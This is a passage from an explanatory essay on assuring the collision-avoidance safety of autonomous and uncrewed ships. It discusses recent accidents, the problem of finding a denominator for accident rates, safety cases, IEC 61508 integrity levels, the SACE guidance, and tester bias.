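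On the known facts, the stall was a reliability failure, and the second boat then failed at the most basic functional task, avoiding a stationary object. A stopped vessel should be among the first scenarios in any simulator, but it is easy to overlook. In DNV's single-target situations, even the slowest target moves at half of own ship's speed.

### Lake Erie

In the first of two civilian accidents, on 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat ran over a small uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie, six miles from Monroe, Michigan. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was operating the research vessel. One person suffered a minor injury, and the uncrewed vessel, worth about $186,000, was a total loss. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) carried out a full investigation and published its findings in October 2026. Schuler (2026) summarises them in *NTSB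 Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*.

The vessel was in a mode that returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet. It could not assess or avoid traffic. A pilot ashore monitored it only passively, which the NTSB found insufficient. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) adds that the pilot was working from home and that the vessel's navigation cameras and video recording were off.

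Other people could hardly see the vessel either. Its fibreglass hull reflected little radar and stood about one foot above the water, in three-foot waves. At 20 knots, the pleasure boat covered 100 metres in ten seconds. AIS would have revealed the vessel, but the pleasure boat was not using it and was too small to be required to. The vessel had no horn or other audible warning.

The software held position as designed, and nothing malfunctioned. The vessel would have passed a test of position-holding on the day of the accident. In the terms of the MASS Code, it was verified but not valid, because the requirement to hold position did not suit a lake full of fast boats. The failure was functional, since the vessel had no look-out and no means of giving way. Almost any standard encounter in a simulator would have revealed this.

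An uncrewed vessel's detectability needs to be tested at sea. A boat approaches at normal speed, steered by someone who does not know where the vessel is, and the team records the distance at which that person notices it. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) lists the NTSB's six recommendations. In one, the NTSB asks NOAA for tests of this sort, and in another it asks NOAA to match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, mode and location. The NTSB also wants the Coast Guard to write national standards. The Coast Guard drafted guidance in 2020 and an internal instruction in 2021 but had published neither by the time of the NTSB report.

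### A wind farm in the North Sea

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) is still investigating a collision in a wind farm 25 miles off Felixstowe. On 19 September 2025, the 22-metre crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* collided with the *X18*, an uncrewed survey vessel less than five metres long. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) records clear skies, a low sun and half a metre of swell. Nobody was hurt. The *Iceni Legend* took on water but returned to port unaided, and the *X18* sank.

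The interim report gives no causes, so it is too early to call the failure functional or non-functional. MAIB has examined the conditions, the rules for uncrewed vessels, and how well the two vessels could see and communicate with each other. The report does not state who or what was steering the *X18*.

One vessel was damaged on its port bow and the other on its starboard side. In an ordinary crossing, that might suggest that the *X18* had to give way. But COLREG requires most other vessels to keep clear of one whose work restricts its ability to manoeuvre, and underwater surveying can count as such work. DNV's test set contains only ordinary power-driven ships, so it does not cover this exception.

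### Crewed ships and suspected interference

Two accidents involving fully crewed ships in 2025 raised suspicions of GNSS interference and provide some evidence of what false positions can do. In May the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea, and the data company Windward attributed this to GPS jamming, based on the ship's erratic AIS track. In June the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided in the Gulf of Oman during heavy interference, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry said initial information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

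The accidents and the interference in both regions are established, but the causal link between them is an inference. An erratic AIS track is good evidence that the receiver was disturbed, but the officers may have been navigating by radar at the time or may have made an unrelated mistake.

If interference did cause the grounding, the failure was non-functional. An equivalent test for an autonomous ship would slowly shift its GNSS position by up to a mile as it passes a shoal. Software that compares the depth under the keel and the radar outline of the coast with the chart should detect the shift.

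The tanker collision is different, because radar detects other ships without GNSS. Interference could have distracted the officers or misplaced the AIS contacts, but the radar would still have shown a large tanker approaching. If the ministry is right, the closest equivalent for software is an ordinary functional test in heavy traffic.

### The missing denominator

These cases became public because an outsider's boat was involved, a person ended up in the water or somebody talked to a journalist. A near miss between two vessels of the same company has none of these features and can go unreported, as can the operation itself. Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reports that the US Coast Guard complained in July 2026 of several uncrewed operations in or near the approaches to major West Coast ports without prior coordination with its Captains of the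 Port, the officers responsible for those waters.

An accident rate also needs a denominator. Operators publish whichever measure looks most favourable, such as hours, kilometres, avoided ships or the share of time in autonomous mode. The *Suzaku* made 107 avoidance manoeuvres in about 400 kilometres, and the *Prism Courage* made about 100 in 10,000 kilometres. The *Suzaku*'s rate per kilometre was about 27 times as high. Most of the difference must be due to traffic, but some may be due to different definitions of avoiding a ship. Kei also notes the lack of a common benchmark for autonomous navigation.

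Encounters would be a better unit than kilometres if everyone counted them the same way. An encounter could be counted whenever another vessel would pass within a mile if both ships held course and speed. If ships cross at random, the number of encounters is proportional to this distance, so an operator who chose two miles would report twice as many encounters and, for the same accidents, half the failure rate.

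The MASS Code's rule that ships keep logs of automated decisions for at least 30 days could help with some of this. For the *Suzaku*, such a log would replace the "99%" figure with the time and position of each takeover.

The rule, however, would not have applied to any of the uncrewed vessels in these accidents, which were small craft or naval boats. The *X18* still lies on the seabed, and a log kept only on board would have been lost with it, so a developer should send at least a summary ashore during the voyage. Thirty days of storage is enough after an obvious collision but too short for a near miss that only appears in a later analysis, unless the ship automatically saves every close encounter and every intervention for longer.

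A log also contains only what the sensors reported, so a near miss caused by a false GNSS position may look like a pass at a safe distance. Keeping the raw radar data alongside the fused traffic picture would let an investigator find the discrepancy.

A common accident rate cannot be calculated if operators keep their logs to themselves. In its white paper, ClassNK accepts that some weaknesses of a new technology will appear only in use, and proposes a shared database of defects and near misses, citing commercial aviation as an example. Seafarers' reports would inform the design of systems, the rules and the safety assessments. A failure rate could be calculated only if the database also recorded uneventful encounters, or at least their number, but nobody has a reason to report them.

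## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Since nobody can yet calculate an accident rate for autonomous ships, a developer has to argue for approval from proofs, simulations, attack tests and trials, each of which addresses a different question. A safety case sets out that argument. It starts with one claim about the ship, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, with a reason why that evidence is enough. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of a safety case, under which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a ferry in a Norwegian fjord therefore does not cover the same software in the Singapore Strait.

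Kelly developed the modern form of the safety case in the late 1990s, according to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022). Carmakers need a safety case to comply with ISO 26262, their functional-safety standard. Developers who follow the MASS Code's approval steps already produce most of what a safety case needs.

### A small case for open water by day

Take the claim "collision avoidance is acceptably safe in open water by day". Nobody can test it until someone defines its terms, for example like this, with invented figures:

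- **Open water:** at least five miles from land, shoals and traffic lanes, with no more than three other vessels within six miles.
- **By day:** the sun is up and visibility is at least five miles.
- **Acceptably safe:** the ship passes too close (under half a mile) or breaks a COLREG duty in at most 1% of encounters.

The developer then attaches evidence. These results are also invented.

| Evidence | What it supports | Gap it leaves |
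|---|---|---|
| Proof that a safety layer permits only manoeuvres that comply with the formalised rules | Correct decisions with one target | Assumes accurate positions; the claim allows three vessels |
| All 55 situations of Pedersen and colleagues passed | Correct decisions in standard combinations | One geometry for each combination |
| No violation in 100,000 guided simulations | No easily found weakness with up to three targets | No failure rate; the search may have blind spots |
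| Correct response to 40 injected faults | Safe behaviour with failed sensors and late data | Faults that are larger than those tested or not on the list |
| False AIS ships never bring own ship within half a mile of a real one | Resistance to false AIS messages | False GNSS signals and attacks on the ship's network |
| 30 staged encounters at sea without a failure | Detection and steering on the real ship | Failure rate could still be 10%; targets break off early |

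Some items of evidence partly fill gaps in others. The search covers encounters with several ships, which the proof leaves out, and the fault tests show what happens when positions are wrong. But no item shows how reliably the sensors detect a small wooden boat. The simulations gave the software a list of targets, so they did not test detection, and the vessels in the sea trial were probably easy to detect. The case therefore needs a seventh item, such as a test with repeated approaches by small boats.

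Suppose the developer adds 300 such approaches, 3,000 random simulated encounters and 1,000 test turns, all without a failure. An encounter can go wrong only if detection, decision or steering fails, so the overall failure rate is at most the sum of the three rates. With the 3/n rule from the section on simulation, the upper bounds add up to

1% (detection) + 0.1% (decisions) + 0.3% (steering) = 1.4%

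No test failed, but the evidence does not support the claimed 1%. Ten times as many simulated encounters would lower the total only to 1.3%, while three times as many small-boat approaches would lower it to 0.7%. Simulated encounters are much cheaper, so a developer will be tempted to add more of them even though they lower the total less.

Even 0.7% is slightly too low. Each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the sum may be as low as 85%. Keeping it at 95% requires a stricter rule of about 4.1/n for each part, which raises the total to almost exactly 1%. The calculation also assumes that all three samples represent the water and traffic the claim covers.

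### How IEC 61508 assigns integrity levels

Functional safety starts from a target for each safety function. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of requirement under IEC 61508: what the function must do, and how probable it must be that the function works when needed. The second kind leads to a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The ranges are these, as listed in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*:

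| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first column of figures is for functions that a ship rarely needs. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, engineers derive the required probability from the demand rate *d* (how often the function is needed) and the hazard rate *h* that corresponds to the tolerable risk:

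probability of failure on demand = *h* / *d*

Suppose a ship loses both its position and its shore link once every two years, and the flag state tolerates a failed emergency stop once in 1,000 years. Then *h*/*d* = 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which is SIL 2.

Collision avoidance runs almost continuously, so the last column applies. One dangerous failure in 1,000 years of operation is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is again SIL 2. With 1,000 encounters a year, that is one failure in a million encounters. Demonstrating this rate by testing would take three million random encounters without a failure. One computer could simulate them in about a year at ten seconds per run, while staging them at sea would take more than 500 years at 16 a day.

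IEC 61508 does not require such a demonstration for software. The software company itemis explains that the figures apply to random hardware failures, because a probability is not a meaningful measure of mistakes in a specification or a program. For such mistakes, the standard prescribes stricter development methods at each higher level. "SIL 2 software" therefore describes the care taken in developing the program, not how often it fails. Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, also doubt whether failure rates for software can be quantified.

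### Barker's collision-avoidance example

Strict development methods work less well for machine learning, since nobody can review a neural network line by line against its specification. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, add that IEC 61508 was written mainly for deterministic systems with stable, well-understood hazards. A learned system's behaviour depends on its training data and conditions at sea, and several organisations may develop it in repeated rounds. Barker and colleagues keep IEC 61508's hazard analysis and risk targets, and add verification methods from IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety that is not a standard.

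Under IEC TR 5469, engineers sort AI by how well existing methods can assure it:

- **Class 1** fits existing standards. An example is a rule-based program that does not learn in operation.
- **Class 2** needs additional methods, which are available. A typical example is a learned perception module with redundancy and a fallback.
- **Class 3** has no adequate methods yet. An example is a controller that goes on learning at sea.

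A separate "level" describes how much control the AI has. In the example by Barker and colleagues, a deep neural network identifies objects in camera images for a vessel's collision avoidance. The network does not learn during operation, and radar provides redundancy, so it belongs to Class 2. The vessel is fully autonomous, so the AI is at Level A1, which means it can make decisions automatically.

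The example then works through one property, "specifiability", which is how well the developer can specify what the network should learn. The developer specifies how much training data to use and which object types, weather and sea areas it should include. Labelling guidelines, several independent annotators and random checks are meant to keep the labels consistent.

This is useful as a list of evidence to collect, but it does not show how much is enough. The example is hypothetical and gives no SIL, estimated failure rate, or minimum number of images or annotators. A developer could follow it in full and still not know whether the network misses one boat in ten or one in 10,000.

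Barker and colleagues would not use Class 3 AI alone for a safety function, but a developer can lower its class by stopping it from learning in service, having a simpler system check its decisions, or adding a fallback. Krasowski and Althoff's verified layer is one such check. Barker and colleagues also suggest that a vessel start under close human control in a narrow range of conditions and gain autonomy as evidence accumulates.

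### SACE starts from the operating context

Under the SACE guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, a developer first defines what the system does autonomously, the conditions in which it works, and the scenarios it may meet there. Each definition needs its own evidence that nothing relevant is missing. In one example, the context for a shuttle bus must list children and adults separately, because "people" would hide differences that matter for safety. The phrase "no more than three other vessels" in the small case above has the same problem, because it covers both a tanker and a wooden boat without AIS, which are very different targets.

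Next, the developer looks for hazardous scenarios that combine a situation, a state of the environment and a decision, for example a vessel crossing from starboard, low sun in the cameras and a decision to hold course. The developer uses these scenarios to derive rules for safe operation, then requirements for the ship and its subsystems, and finally tests or proofs for each requirement. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal proofs with caution and only together with testing.

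SACE also requires a separate argument for operation outside the defined context. The ship has to recognise when it is leaving that context, make the transition safely and keep the risk low afterwards. In the small case, an argument that covers only open water by day leaves out nightfall, which is certain to come, and a fourth vessel, which may appear at any time.

The research vessel on Lake Erie shows why the starting point of an analysis matters. An analysis of its position-holding alone would have found nothing wrong, but one that started from its surroundings would have had to include fast pleasure boats. Hake, Austel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that functional safety is insufficient for automated ships because the specification itself may have gaps.

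Barker's method and SACE can be used together. Barker and colleagues want their results to feed into a safety case, not replace it. SACE leaves machine-learning components to separate guidance. It covers only the time before deployment, and many of its examples are about cars and robots. It also assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe".

### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the software passes all 55 benchmark situations and a search then finds 12 collisions. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark tests only fixed geometries. But the collisions matter more, since further passes cannot offset them. The developer should check that they are not simulator errors, that they lie within the claimed context, and that a competently handled ship could have avoided them. If any remain, the developer should correct the software and search again, or at least estimate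 how often such encounters occur at sea.

Redefining the context to exclude the 12 collisions is legitimate only if the ship can recognise the new limit in time and stay within it. Reducing the maximum wind speed may work, because a ship can measure wind and choose when to sail. Excluding encounters with two ships crossing from opposite sides would not work, because own ship does not control when they occur.

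Conflicts between security and safety are easier to miss, because each measure may pass its own test. In the crossing encounter, own ship turns five minutes before the collision and can afford a delay of 88 seconds before it passes closer than half a mile. Now suppose the avoidance program crashes just before the turn:

- The program takes 60 seconds to restart.
- A remote operator needs 35 seconds to log in and authorise it to steer again.
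- The program waits another 15 seconds to confirm each target on radar, as a defence against false contacts.

Each delay is well under 88 seconds, but together they add up to 110 seconds, and the ships pass 0.45 miles apart. The developer could let the program resume without a login, but then an intruder who can crash it may also be able to restart it in an altered state. A better solution might be a backup program that steers during the restart.

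Under a general provision of IMO's MASS Code for such cases, developers who assess the risks of one function should also consider and mitigate the consequences for the others. That is difficult if the security team writes a separate document. The car industry already has a security standard that requires its own assurance case, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025). For a ship, one shared time budget would have revealed the problem before any test.

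### As safe as a conventional ship

The MASS Code's criterion is equivalence with a conventional ship. Rajabally and Wylie compare this with the usual engineering principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Equivalence is less demanding, but also more ambiguous and harder to demonstrate. For example, suppose a cheap second radar would halve the collision risk on a ship that is already as safe as a crewed one. The engineering principle would require the radar, but equivalence would not.

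The main difficulty is that nobody has measured how often crewed ships handle an encounter badly. Accident statistics are a poor substitute. Rajabally and Wylie cite European data for 2014 to 2021 in which human behaviour influenced 81.1% of the contributing factors in accidents and incidents. The data leave out encounters in which an officer prevented an accident, and software will make mistakes of its own, so the figure does not show what share of accidents software would prevent. Vasanthan and colleagues also consider human behaviour too complex to provide an easy baseline.

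A flag state could create a limited baseline of human performance by putting experienced officers and the software through the same simulated encounters. It could compare passing distances and rule violations, but collisions would be too rare to compare. It would also have to decide whether to judge the software against the average officer or a good one. Officers are likely to be more alert in a simulator than on a real bridge at four in the morning, so the baseline would probably overstate how well they perform at sea.

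An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose crewed ships have 80 collisions with large vessels and 20 with small boats over some period, while autonomous ships in the same traffic have 8 and 40. The total falls from 100 to 48, but collisions with small boats double. The autonomous ships would meet a criterion based only on the total, though fishing crews would have good reason to object.

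Hawkins and colleagues warn that direct comparison may not work in any case, because people may tolerate a different level of risk when the system is autonomous. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that an autonomous ship may also affect other traffic, by responding to a collision course differently from a human officer and confusing nearby crews. Tests in which the target ships follow fixed tracks cannot reveal this effect.

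### What an update does to old evidence

Suppose the developer retrains the network that plans manoeuvres and changes nothing else. The flag state is responsible for the surveys that follow an update, but the developer has to decide which evidence is still valid. In the small case, the proof about the safety layer and the tests of detection and steering remain valid. The benchmark, the search, the random encounters, the attack test and most of the fault tests depend on the planner, so the developer has to repeat them.

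Repeating the sea trial for a new software version is expensive. The developer can first feed the sensor data recorded in the trial to the new version and compare its commands with the old version's. If the commands are the same throughout an encounter, the old result still applies. After the first difference, the recording no longer applies, and the developer has to continue in a simulator or repeat the encounter at sea.

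Evidence can become invalid when the operating context changes, even if the software stays the same. If the ship moves from the North Sea to waters full of wooden fishing boats, the proof and the steering tests still hold, but the detection tests may not. Developers often use standard argument patterns to make safety cases reusable. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) cautions that researchers have sometimes validated such patterns only on simple examples, such as part of the safety case for a simplified airbag controller.

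Regulation gives limited help with updates. According to Vasanthan and colleagues, European rules for marine equipment make manufacturers consider design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests. Software that keeps learning at sea makes the problem worse because there is no clear moment of change. Vasanthan and colleagues expect that a single approval may not be enough for such systems, which may need continuous assessment.

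### Testers' trust, and the risk of confirmation bias

Someone has to judge whether the combined evidence is convincing. The 2025 paper by Vasanthan and colleagues, who work at DNV, is about how people who test autonomous navigation systems come to trust them. It is a discussion paper based on regulations and earlier research. No testers took part, and it reports no interviews or experiments, so its account of trust is a set of plausible proposals.

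In that account, a program generates and scores most of the encounters. The tester sets up the process, checks its results and runs individual cases by hand. These cases are chosen from past accidents, known problem areas and weaknesses seen earlier. Through this work, the tester gradually forms a mental picture of what the system can and cannot do. Consistent behaviour in such cases would increase trust in the system, and unexplained failures would presumably reduce it.

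An experiment could test whether this trust is accurate. Researchers could give testers several versions of a navigation system, some with planted faults, and see whether the testers trust the faulty ones less. In the closest interview study, Schmitz (2025) interviewed 21 potential operators of an autonomous maritime system, not testers, and notes that the findings cannot be generalised.

Critics also worry that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because the author starts with the conclusion that the ship is safe and then looks for evidence to support it. Even an honest developer may describe the 55 passes in detail, explain away the 12 collisions as unrealistic, and never run the small-boat trials. A well-organised argument can make this worse, because a diagram that looks complete discourages readers from asking what is missing. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security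 Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* also found hardly any quality checks on security cases in the literature it reviewed.

Supporters reply that an independent challenger can counter the bias. Many flag states already appoint outside bodies to check equipment and hold them to strict requirements on competence, integrity and impartiality. Third-party testers can treat the software as a closed box and judge only its behaviour. SACE helps them by marking the points in an argument that need separate evidence of confidence, such as whether the list of hazards is complete.

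The reply is convincing if the challenger can do more than read the finished document. The challenger should be free to argue the opposite, that collision avoidance is unsafe in open water by day, and should have the access and computing time to look for evidence. The developer should record the test plan and pass marks in advance and hand over every result, including failed runs, so that the challenger isn't limited to evidence the developer selected.

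DNV's researchers make a reasonable case for third-party testers, but DNV sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. A challenger whom the developer chooses and pays may also hold back criticism for fear of losing a client. The flag state could reduce this pressure by choosing the challenger itself and charging the developer.
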